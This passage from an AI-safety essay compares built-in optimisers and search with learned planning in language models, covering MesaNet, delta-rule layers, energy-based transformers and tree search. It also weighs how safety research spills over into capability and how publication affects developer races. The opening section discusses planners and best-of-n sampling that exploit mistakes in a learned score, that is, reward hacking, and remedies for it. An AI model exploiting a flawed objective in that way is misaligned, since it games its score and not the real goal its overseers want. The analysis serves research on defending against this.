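The simplest remedy is to search less. In the example above, developers could stop at 100 options, but they would only know to stop there if they knew about the disasters.

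A softer choice needs less knowledge. Instead of always taking the best-scoring option, the system can choose each option $i$, with score $s_i$, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{s_i/T}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, the system almost always chooses the highest-scoring plan, while at a high one its choice is almost random. Suppose three plans score 2, 2.5 and 10, and engineers suspect that the 10 is a mistake. An ordinary planner always chooses the plan that scored 10. The system chooses it 70% of the time with $T = 5$ and about 42% of the time with $T = 20$. If the 10 is a mistake, the softer choice prevents some of the harm but far from all of it. If the 10 is correct, a system with $T = 20$ passes up an excellent plan more often than not. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies a similar variant of best-of-n.

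Another approach is to lower the score of options that the objective is likely to misjudge. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies this pessimism to answers from language models, and its results kept improving as the number of samples grew. Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data may well share some.

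For robots, *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to the actions an existing controller would take, since the world model is more reliable there. It reports that this reduces but doesn't eliminate exploitation of the model. Planning over fewer steps also helps, because errors build up. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 5-step plan has about a 95% chance of going as predicted, and a 50-step plan about 60%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a number of steps within which the model cannot reverse a ranking by more than a chosen tolerance. A planner limited to that horizon can't use plans whose benefits come later.

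These remedies sacrifice the most performance where search is most useful. Engineers who ask a planner for a better alloy want one that nobody has tried, but a learned score is least reliable for alloys unlike those in its training data. A cautious planner will favour small variations on known alloys, while a less cautious one may find a much better alloy or one that scores well but isn't strong. The engineers can't tell which they have from the score alone.

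## Do built-in optimisers perform well enough to be adopted?

Most developers choose an architecture for how well it performs, not how easy it is to inspect. They will therefore not adopt a built-in optimiser that performs worse than the usual design, and its safety benefits will go unused. If it performs better, it will spread quickly, but dangerous capabilities will also arrive sooner.

The best result for safety would be a design that performs about as well as the usual one but no better, because careful developers could switch to it without losing anything and careless ones would gain nothing from it. Dalrymple's argument requires at least that the design perform about as well as the usual one. This result is hard to achieve, because a new design that only matches the old one in quality may still be much slower or much cheaper to run.

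In early 2022 there was little evidence about language models. Dalrymple listed only one result under language processing, ∂-Explainer, which combined a convex solver with a small language model in 2021. Since then, researchers have tested larger models, mostly with other kinds of optimiser.

### MesaNet against transformers

MesaNet is a language model that uses Mesa layers instead of attention. In 2025, von Oswald and colleagues trained it at three sizes (140 million, 440 million and 940 million weights) on SlimPajama, a public collection of text and code. For comparison, they also trained a transformer and several recurrent networks, whose memory has a fixed size. All the models trained on the same data in the same order, and those compared at each size had nearly the same number of weights. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, separately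 for each model.

They measured *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 14 is about as bad as choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. These are averages over six collections of text, and lower is better:

| Weights | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 15 billion | 21.26 | 23.23 | 21.56 | 21.47 |
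| 140 million | 50 billion | 19.89 | 21.73 | 20.35 | 20.34 |
| 440 million | 15 billion | 17.15 | 18.37 | 17.00 | 16.93 |
| 440 million | 50 billion | 15.66 | 16.69 | 15.79 | 15.67 |
| 940 million | 15 billion | 15.31 | 16.27 | 15.25 | 15.17 |
| 940 million | 50 billion | 13.79 | 14.58 | 13.87 | 13.79 |

MesaNet beats the other two recurrent networks in every row, though its lead over Gated DeltaNet is under 1%. Its performance relative to the transformer improves as the models grow but worsens as the training data grows. At 940 million weights, for example, it leads the transformer by 0.14 after 15 billion tokens and is level with it after 50 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so these results don't show which would be ahead at that scale.

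Von Oswald and colleagues write in their introduction that MesaNet has lower perplexity on SlimPajama than the transformer at all three sizes. But in their results for the smallest models, the transformer had the lower perplexity after 50 billion tokens, at 15.81 compared with 16.05 for MesaNet.

The averages also hide a difference in where each model does well. Most of the recurrent networks predict the first 64 or so tokens of a text better than the transformer does, and MesaNet keeps its lead past the 512th token. Later in the text, the transformer is better. The same pattern appears when the models have to use what they have read. These are the scores of the models with 940 million weights, including a transformer that can look back only 1,024 tokens:

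| Test | Transformer | Transformer, last 1,024 tokens | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling details from the text | 52.27 | 40.84 | 39.54 | 41.79 |
| Reasoning that benefits from a long context | 45.54 | 45.68 | 44.84 | 45.03 |
| Reasoning that needs little context | 51.62 | 51.35 | 50.76 | 50.49 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 6.98 | 6.66 | 8.90 | 10.10 |

MesaNet is best at unscrambling words, which suggests that refitting a small model to the examples helps when the task is to learn a rule. But it does worse than the full transformer at translating from examples, and is more than 10 points behind at recalling details. The recall gap was about the same at 440 million weights, so making the model larger didn't close it.

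The recall problem comes from MesaNet's fixed-size memory. Suppose a document lists forty people's phone numbers and ends by asking for one of them. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so it can look up the right number when it reaches the question. MesaNet must store all forty in its matrices before it reaches the question. Each of its keys has 128 components, and at most 128 such keys can be perpendicular to one another, so a matrix can't store more than 128 associations without error. Solving the regression exactly makes the best use of this memory but doesn't enlarge it.

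MesaNet handles texts longer than those in training far better than the transformer, but a very simple change to the transformer removes most of the gap. At 4,000 tokens, double the training length, the largest MesaNet had an average perplexity of about 11.7 and the transformer 60.5. Limiting the transformer to the last 1,024 tokens lowered its perplexity to about 12.0.

### The price of solving exactly

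The Mesa layer's solver multiplies a matrix by a vector at every step, so with $k$ steps the layer needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as plain linear attention. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), by a different team, names this as one of the design's two main drawbacks.

Attention gets more expensive as the text gets longer, whereas the Mesa layer doesn't. Ignoring constant factors, attention needs about $nt$ operations for a new token, where $n$ is the key size and $t$ is the number of tokens so far, and the Mesa layer needs about $kn^2$. The two are equal at

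$$t = kn.$$

With 30 steps and keys of 128 numbers, the break-even point is 3,840 tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found that letting the solver stop when its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about 9 steps without making predictions worse. This lowers the break-even point to around 1,150 tokens.

The extra arithmetic slows the model down less than these figures suggest. When a chip generates text one token at a time, it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so it can do more arithmetic without taking much longer. On an H100 chip, MesaNet generated text about as fast as Gated DeltaNet. This is a large improvement on the 2023 version of the layer, which was about ten times slower to train at around 400 million weights and had a perplexity about 23% higher. Von Oswald and colleagues still call the extra computation at inference MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

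### The delta rule in released models

Developers of large models have adopted a cheaper and much weaker relative of the Mesa layer. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which corrects the fitted matrix once per token:

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the newest token, with $\beta_t$ as the step size. The "gated" version also shrinks the old matrix a little each time.

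Suppose the layer has stored the value 4 under the key $(1, 0)$, so that $\Phi = (4, 0)$. The next token has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value 3. The layer predicts 2.4, an error of 0.6. With a step size of 1 and no fading, it adds $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ to $\Phi$, giving $\Phi = (4.36, 0.48)$. The new key returns 3, but the old one returns 4.36 instead of 4. The matrix $(4, 0.75)$ would return the correct value for both keys, and a Mesa layer with a small regulariser would come close to it.

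One gradient step is a very weak form of optimisation. The layer computes one correction without comparing it with alternatives, and it doesn't check whether the total error went down. Over a long text it makes thousands of corrections, but each responds to a new example, so it never goes back to improve its fit to the old ones. It is doubtful whether this meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser, and by Vendrov's standard it would hardly count as search.

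Several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) use layers of this kind. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another company's language model. In the later Qwen3.5, only 25% of the layers use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *TokenGate* (2026) describes the rest as Gated DeltaNet, which makes 18 of the 24 layers in the two-billion-weight version. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention.

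*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the same mixture of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer. The mixture beat a transformer with full attention on eight of nine selected benchmarks, though according to the paper, this comparison doesn't show which component caused each improvement.

Other evidence suggests that the delta rule's advantage in quality may not last as models grow. In the small models of *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.79 points better than attention's when the layers were 128 numbers wide. The lead fell to 2.55 at a width of 256 and 1.12 at 512, and at 1,024 attention was ahead by 0.10. The memory saving doesn't shrink as models grow. A Gated DeltaNet layer uses the same amount of memory however long the text is, so it is attractive for long documents even if it predicts no better.

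In models that mix linear and attention layers, the attention layers make up for the linear layers' poor recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers in these models help to work out what to look for, and the attention layers retrieve it. Developers therefore don't need the linear layers to have perfect recall, which weakens the case for using an exact solver.

### Attempts at a stronger step

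Researchers have tried many designs between the delta rule and the Mesa layer. Titans (2024) adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous corrections. Atlas (2025) fits its memory to a sliding window of recent tokens, and that memory can be a small nonlinear network instead of a matrix.

It is hard to tell how much either improves on simpler layers. Von Oswald and colleagues object that both papers used a single learning rate for every model, which could make the rival models look worse than they are. In their own smallest models, the best rate after 15 billion tokens was three times as high for MesaNet as for Gated DeltaNet. They add that the Atlas paper took some of its baseline results from earlier work that used a different tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and perplexities aren't directly comparable if the tokens differ. Von Oswald and colleagues have a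 competing design, but their objections are easy to check and seem fair.

*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) is closer to the Mesa layer because it also solves a regression with a penalty on large entries, using earlier tokens as well as the newest one. The paper claims the layer is optimal only among those with a linear memory. Preconditioned DeltaNet tries to add some information about curvature (how quickly the slope changes in each direction) to the delta rule. NVIDIA's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) keeps the basic rule but controls erasing and writing separately.

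Kimi Delta Attention also keeps the single correction and improves the forgetting. Gated DeltaNet fades its whole matrix at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention fades each row at its own rate, so it can keep some kinds of information for longer. The survey *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule and shows that it reduces to Gated DeltaNet's if all the rates are equal.

This modest change seems to help at least as much as an exact solver. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, the AliceAI developers found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the training loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. If they measured loss in the usual units, perplexity fell by about 2%. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with the Mesa layer lowered perplexity by only 0.6% in the largest models von Oswald and colleagues trained. The two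 experiments used different data and model sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why a developer might leave the solver out.

### Energy-based transformers

An energy-based transformer does a more substantial search. For every token, it starts with a random guess at the next token's probabilities and improves the guess by gradient descent on a learned energy function. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with a standard modern transformer recipe at sizes up to 800 million weights.

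In a comparison of two models with identical training, the energy-based model did worse on text like its training data but better on three of four other tests. Lower perplexity is better:

| Text | Transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary mathematics questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
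| Matching brackets (Dyck languages) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

Gladstone and colleagues also found that extra computation at inference improved their model's perplexity by up to 29%, while the ordinary transformer couldn't improve its prediction of a given token at all. The comparison is a little unfair, since an ordinary transformer uses extra computation by writing out its reasoning, though Gladstone and colleagues say their models were too small to benefit from doing so.

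Gladstone and colleagues' main claim is that energy-based transformers improve faster than ordinary ones as training grows, by up to 35% on some measures, and so would overtake them at the scale of today's largest models. When they would overtake depends heavily on how much faster they improve. Suppose the ordinary transformer's perplexity falls in proportion to $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, and the energy-based model starts 6.6% behind, as in the table. If its exponent is 35% larger, it catches up after about 6 times more computation. If the exponent is only 5% larger, it needs over 300,000 times more. Gladstone and colleagues report that their model's advantage was large for data but only slight for computation, which matters most to a developer with a fixed budget.

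Training and inference also take more compute, because the model has to compute gradients even to make a prediction, and badly chosen settings can make training unstable. Developers can't convert an existing language model by fine-tuning it, so they would have to train a large one from scratch to find out whether the trend holds. The published results come from the team that proposed the design, so an independent test at a larger scale would be especially valuable.

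### Learned reasoning instead of tree search

Since 2024 the greatest gains from extra computation at inference have come from training language models to reason in text. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 with public weights and a technical report. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its steps, although nobody wrote a procedure for exploring alternatives.

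The engineers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, AlphaZero's method, and reported it as an unsuccessful attempt. The first of their two reasons was the size of the search. If each chess position has 30 legal moves, there are $30^4$, or 810,000, ways to play four moves in a row. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{20}$ ways to write the next four. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.

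The other reason was that the search relies on a network that judges unfinished solutions, which the engineers found hard to train. Without a good one, DeepSeek could not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle, in which the search and the evaluations improve each other. Its engineers did think that tree search could improve answers at inference if they already had a good evaluation network. One team's failure with the models of early 2025 doesn't prove that the method can't work. Gladstone and colleagues mention earlier work that combined tree search with language models and needed thousands or even millions of samples for the best performance.

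They also point out that the rival method, this kind of reinforcement learning, needs answers that are easy to check. It was less helpful for tasks such as writing, at least in mid-2025.

Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish full architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the models contain delta-rule layers or anything stronger. The models do still reason in text, since OpenAI could hardly have measured how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning otherwise. Some products may also run a simple search around the model. Google, for instance, said in 2025 that its Deep Think mode explores several lines of thought in parallel before answering. But this is much simpler than AlphaZero's tree search, and most of the skill in choosing what to try next still comes from training.

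### Where written search and solvers still win

Board games remain the clearest case of built-in search improving performance. In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the complete program was rated 5,185 at Go, and its network without search was rated 3,055. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. Later networks have become strong without search, but a program that can look ahead with perfect knowledge of the rules has a large advantage.

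Formal proof has a similar structure, because a proof checker can decide with certainty whether each step is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method to formal proof, and a separate geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by reasoning in ordinary prose. Written search therefore works well in formal proof, but it no longer has a clear lead in competition mathematics.

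Solvers are also unlikely to be replaced for controlling robots and power stations, because they offer guarantees. A language model that reasoned in text would usually be too slow for this as well.

In all these fields, engineers can write down the rules, the constraints or the test of success. For tasks where they can't, such as being a good assistant, learned reasoning has so far done better than hand-written search.

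Of the four designs, only layers that fit a model to the context are clearly used in released general-purpose language models, and only in the weak form of the delta rule. The exact Mesa layer hasn't been shown to work beyond about a billion weights, and energy-based transformers are at a similar stage. Solver layers with constraints are used in specialised systems but, as far as is publicly known, not inside large language models. Tree search is well established in games, and developers can add it around a language model, but DeepSeek's attempt to use it in training failed.

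The delta rule's success does little to bring about the substitution Dalrymple hoped for. The rule replaces some attention layers but doesn't take over planning from the rest of the network. Developers chose it mainly to save memory and computation on long texts, so it makes general-purpose models cheaper to run.

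## Who gains when the research is published?

A developer can adopt the delta rule to save memory without knowing or caring about the safety arguments for built-in optimisers, and the same is true of any published method. *Spillover* is the gain in general AI capability that comes from safety work, and people who want to avoid research on built-in optimisers expect it to be large. A few past cases give some idea of its size, although people dispute what would have happened without the safety work.

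### From mesa-optimisers to MesaNet

The Mesa layer looks like a clear example of spillover. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues used the word "mesa-optimiser" for a danger. In 2023 von Oswald's group applied it to the optimisation they found in small transformers, and designed a layer that performs that optimisation exactly. In 2025 a team mostly at Google built MesaNet from that layer, and it roughly matched a transformer at sizes up to about a billion weights.

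But the mathematics came from elsewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues place the layer in a line of work on *fast weights* that goes back to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. A network with fast weights keeps a small linear model in its internal activity and updates it as it reads. The delta rule dates from 1960, the conjugate gradient solver from the early 1950s, and the theory of the best linear memory from 1973. Amos and Kolter showed in 2017 how to train a network through a solver's answer.

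Other researchers were close to MesaNet's design. In 2023 Garnelo and Czarnecki published an "intention layer", which von Oswald and colleagues treat as MesaNet's layer used in models that don't generate a sequence token by token. Atlas appeared at about the same time as MesaNet.

The 2019 paper certainly supplied the name, and it may also have encouraged the group to look for optimisers inside transformers. But the search also came from the question of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, which many people with no interest in safety were asking too. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the group's 2022 paper, was mainly about that question, though it already called trained transformers mesa-optimisers. The intention layer makes it a fairly safe guess that, without the 2019 paper, someone would have built much the same layer within a year or so and called it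 something else.

Parallel training made the layer practical, and it had nothing to do with safety. The 2025 team could train the layer this way because the expensive part of each solver step has the same form as gated linear attention, for which other people had already written fast code.

So both the spillover and the benefit to safety were small in this case. The 2023 experiments somewhat improved understanding of learned optimisers, but nobody is publicly known to have used a Mesa layer to make a system easier to control.

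### H3 and tests from interpretability

H3 is a stronger case because its designers used interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained networks) to decide what to build. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie".

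In December 2022 Fu, Dao and colleagues turned this ability into a test for recurrent layers and added a related test, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then has to complete one of them. The recurrent layers they started from did badly on both. They designed H3 to remember earlier tokens and compare them with the current one, as the tests require. It matched attention on the tests and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on web text. A mixed model that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point. The later Mamba architecture reuses part of H3's design.

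However, researchers working on fast weights were already testing networks on recall of stored pairs in 2016. Anyone comparing recurrent networks with transformers could have noticed that the recurrent ones were bad at recall. Interpretability research probably saved H3's designers some time, but they might well have found the same weakness without it.

The case is still a warning, because Anthropic's researchers had explained something a transformer can do, without proposing a new architecture, and other people used the explanation as a specification. A good test for learned planning could also be used to build more capable systems. Safety researchers would use it to check whether a built-in planner weakens learned planning, but someone else could train networks to score higher on it.

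### Training from human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, as a step towards systems that do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

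Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that people can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. He also thought RLHF had added little to capability so far, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well for the products of the time. He expected RLHF to become more valuable later, but thought somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then. He added that without RLHF people would underestimate their models for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt afterwards.

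Critics, including Oliver Habryka, replied that the method helped make ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT drew a great deal of money and new competitors into AI. This objection is harder to answer, because investment needn't be proportional to technical improvement. If a chatbot trained only by imitation had been 90% as good, it might have become just as popular a few months later, or it might have fallen just short of what it took to get the public's attention. There is no way to test which would have happened.

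The dispute suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to the spillover from built-in optimisers. A robot that visibly plans its way around an unfamiliar kitchen might start an investment boom, while a layer that lowers perplexity by half a percent probably wouldn't. Investors have already given AMI Labs over a billion dollars to work on planning agents.

### What others would have done anyway

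All three cases raise the question of *replaceability*. A researcher's effect is the difference between what happens with their work and what would have happened without it, given what others would have done instead.

Suppose a researcher publishes a faster solver layer today, and another group would have published an equivalent one in six months. The field gets the layer six months early. If dangerous capability is three years away and nobody builds on the layer in those six months, the capability still arrives at the same time. If people do build on it, the capability might arrive up to about six months sooner.

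The same reasoning reduces the benefit to safety, so it matters which part of the work is harder to replace. If others would have built the layer in six months anyway, but would have taken three years to get to experiments on reading its objective, a safety researcher does far more good by running those experiments than by improving the solver.

People can also misuse the argument that an idea will come out without them. Ten groups might each say this truthfully, even though the idea wouldn't come out if all ten held back.

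Laboratories reported in 2026 that AI systems do a growing share of their research. Nobody has measured how this affects replaceability, so what follows is inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies rules for slowing AI using a scenario that gives a sense of scale. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. Between those points, research becomes ten times as fast with the same computing power. If discoveries sped up equally, an idea that rivals would have needed ten months to find would take them one month.

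Publishing a capability idea would then speed up its arrival by less. But developers would also adopt published ideas faster, because AI systems could start testing a new layer as soon as the paper appeared. The laboratories with the most computing power would gain most from this.

Safety research could speed up too, though probably unevenly. A program can measure how a new layer affects perplexity, so AI systems can try thousands of variants with little supervision. It is harder to check automatically whether someone has understood a learned objective, because a mistake may only show up when the system later fails. AI will therefore probably be able to replace human work on solvers sooner than human work on interpreting learned objectives.

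### What publication does to a race

So far, we have assumed that publication changes only how many ideas other developers have. It may also change how careful they are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability $s$. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at $1 - e$ and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is the *enmity* between the teams.

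Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the follower has to choose a level just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore

$$s = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

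With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If publication lets the follower cut the lead to 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

In this model, publishing a method that helps both teams equally does no harm, because the lead stays the same. The harm comes when the leading team publishes something its followers lack. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, and publication gives them some of that information.

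Built-in optimisers might also reduce the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety, an effect the original model doesn't include. If they halved that amount, the leader could maintain a safety level of $2\Delta/e$. With the smaller lead of 0.2, that brings the leader's safety level back to 0.8. Publishing a method that halved both the lead and the capability given up per unit of safety would then leave the risk where it started, at 20%.

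Real people may respond differently. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. If laboratories behave like this, helping a follower catch up could make the follower more careful, even if it made the leader less careful. A simplified game is weak evidence about laboratories, but it is a reason to doubt that a wide lead is always safer.

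Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found in a 2022 model that a safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. Racers may respond to the added safety by going faster. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the security dilemma of an arms race with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and an advantage for whoever is first.

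Publishing a technique that makes AI safer could still raise the risk of disaster if it leads developers to work less carefully. Suppose a developer can work carefully, with a 5% risk of disaster, or fast, with a 30% risk, and will accept up to 20 extra percentage points of risk for the speed. The difference is 25 points, so the developer works carefully. Then someone publishes a technique that halves both risks. The difference is now 12.5 points, so the developer works fast and the risk rises from 5% to 15%. A technique that cut both risks by less than a fifth would have lowered the risk, because the developer would have stayed careful. With a larger cut, the developer would work fast, and the risk would fall below 5% only if the cut were more than five-sixths.

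Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race over many rounds. Careful developers move at speed 1 and pay extra for their precautions. Careless ones move at a higher speed $v$, but lose everything with some probability. If the final prize is large, the outcome depends on that probability:

- Above $1 - 1/(3v)$, developers learn to be careful.
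- Between $1 - 1/v$ and $1 - 1/(3v)$, everyone would be better off being careful, but most developers are careless.
- Below $1 - 1/v$, being careless is better even for the group as a whole.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. The last case depends on the assumption that only careless developers suffer from their disasters, which would be false for a catastrophe that affected everyone.

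This model helps explain why Dalrymple's condition about performance matters so much. A careless developer takes the whole final prize even if it is only slightly faster, so cutting its speed advantage from 50% to 10% lowers the upper threshold only from 78% to 70%. If the safe design were exactly as fast, the careless developer would have to share the prize. A built-in optimiser that nearly matches the usual design might therefore do much less for safety than one that fully matches it.

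### When safety research also advances capability

Gan's scenario shows how spillover from safety research to capability research could affect rules for slowing AI. At the start, one laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. In one version, a fifth of the computing power used for safety research also counts as capability research.

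The table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The first three rules each delay development by up to a year, and the last doesn't delay it.

| Rule | No spillover | With spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Pause capability research and use its computing power for safety | 54.8 | 48.7 |
| Cap the monthly risk of catastrophe | 10.5 | −23.9 |
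| Take computing power for safety from customers only | 29.1 | 27.7 |

Spillover weakens the pause because capability keeps advancing during it. It has a much larger effect on the risk cap, which goes from reducing the chance of catastrophe to raising it by 23.9 percentage points. Under the cap, the laboratory slows down when the risk gets too high and moves the spare computing power to safety research. If safety research also advances capability, the laboratory may have to cut that too in order to slow down enough. It then learns less about safety and spends longer with dangerous systems, which probably explains the rise.

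*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who has to fix the division of computing power before knowing how well safety research works. Without spillover, the regulator's choice is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best choice with full knowledge. With spillover, it can be 5.90 points worse when the regulator allows only a small loss of service to customers.

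Most of this loss is a missed opportunity, and it does not mean that the safety research backfired. In the simplest version with spillover, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% makes capability research less than 2% faster, and the chance of catastrophe is 58.68% instead of 58.05%. Faster progress also leaves customers better off, and a regulator who had known this could have used that gain to pay for more safety research.

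Gan presents these figures as the consequences of a scenario, not as estimates. Gan assumes the one-fifth spillover and represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on the delay, so the model can't show how a rival would respond to published research. It does show that even moderate spillover can matter a great deal under one policy and hardly at all under another.

### Open, delayed and partial publication

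Short of the legal restrictions in the treaty drafts, researchers can publish everything, wait before publishing, or publish only the parts that help safety.

Open publication most helps safety researchers outside the large laboratories, who can't study work that is kept secret. Jenner and colleagues could look for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero because anyone can download the network. Secrecy would also make it harder for countries to work together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would make it much harder for them to cooperate on essential safety research. But open publication gives careless developers the same help as careful ones, so it neither rewards good behaviour nor punishes bad behaviour. Han and colleagues count sharing knowledge and staff with careful developers as such a reward, and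 refusing to work with careless ones as such a punishment.

Delaying publication helps only if nobody else publishes the idea in the meantime. Holding MesaNet back for a year would have achieved little, since Atlas came out at about the same time. The laboratory that made the discovery can also still use it during the delay. A company that keeps a better planner secret for a year gains a year's advantage, and outside researchers have a year less to find its faults. The secrecy may be worthwhile if the company is unusually careful and uses the time for safety work. If AI systems make rediscovery faster, each month of delay will probably achieve less.

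Partial publication works fairly well for some research on built-in optimisers. For example, researchers could have published the evidence that transformers learn to fit models as they read, which is useful for safety, without the method that made the Mesa layer fast to train. But anyone who has the layer's formula can look for a faster way to compute it. Another difficulty is that, in the H3 work, capability researchers used the kind of diagnostic that a safety researcher would want to publish.

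In their 2023 post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish work with little such potential widely. Someone still has to decide which work belongs in each group, and laboratories find it hard to separate the two kinds even in their own accounts. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power goes to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

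For built-in optimisers, the case for open publication is strongest for experiments on whether networks still learn their own search, methods for reading learned objectives, and reports of failures. Few other people will do this work, and most of it would add little to capability. The case is weakest for faster layers and stronger planners for general-purpose models, which companies already have good reasons to develop. Under the timing test, a safety researcher who has developed a faster layer or stronger planner should ask how much sooner publishing it would bring safe methods. Many of these results may hardly bring them sooner at all.

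Researchers could also report how much a safety method improves ordinary performance, which would help others judge the spillover. In Gan's second model, knowing whether spillover exists removes the whole 5.90-point loss, but the loss stays the same if people learn only whether safety research is unproductive.
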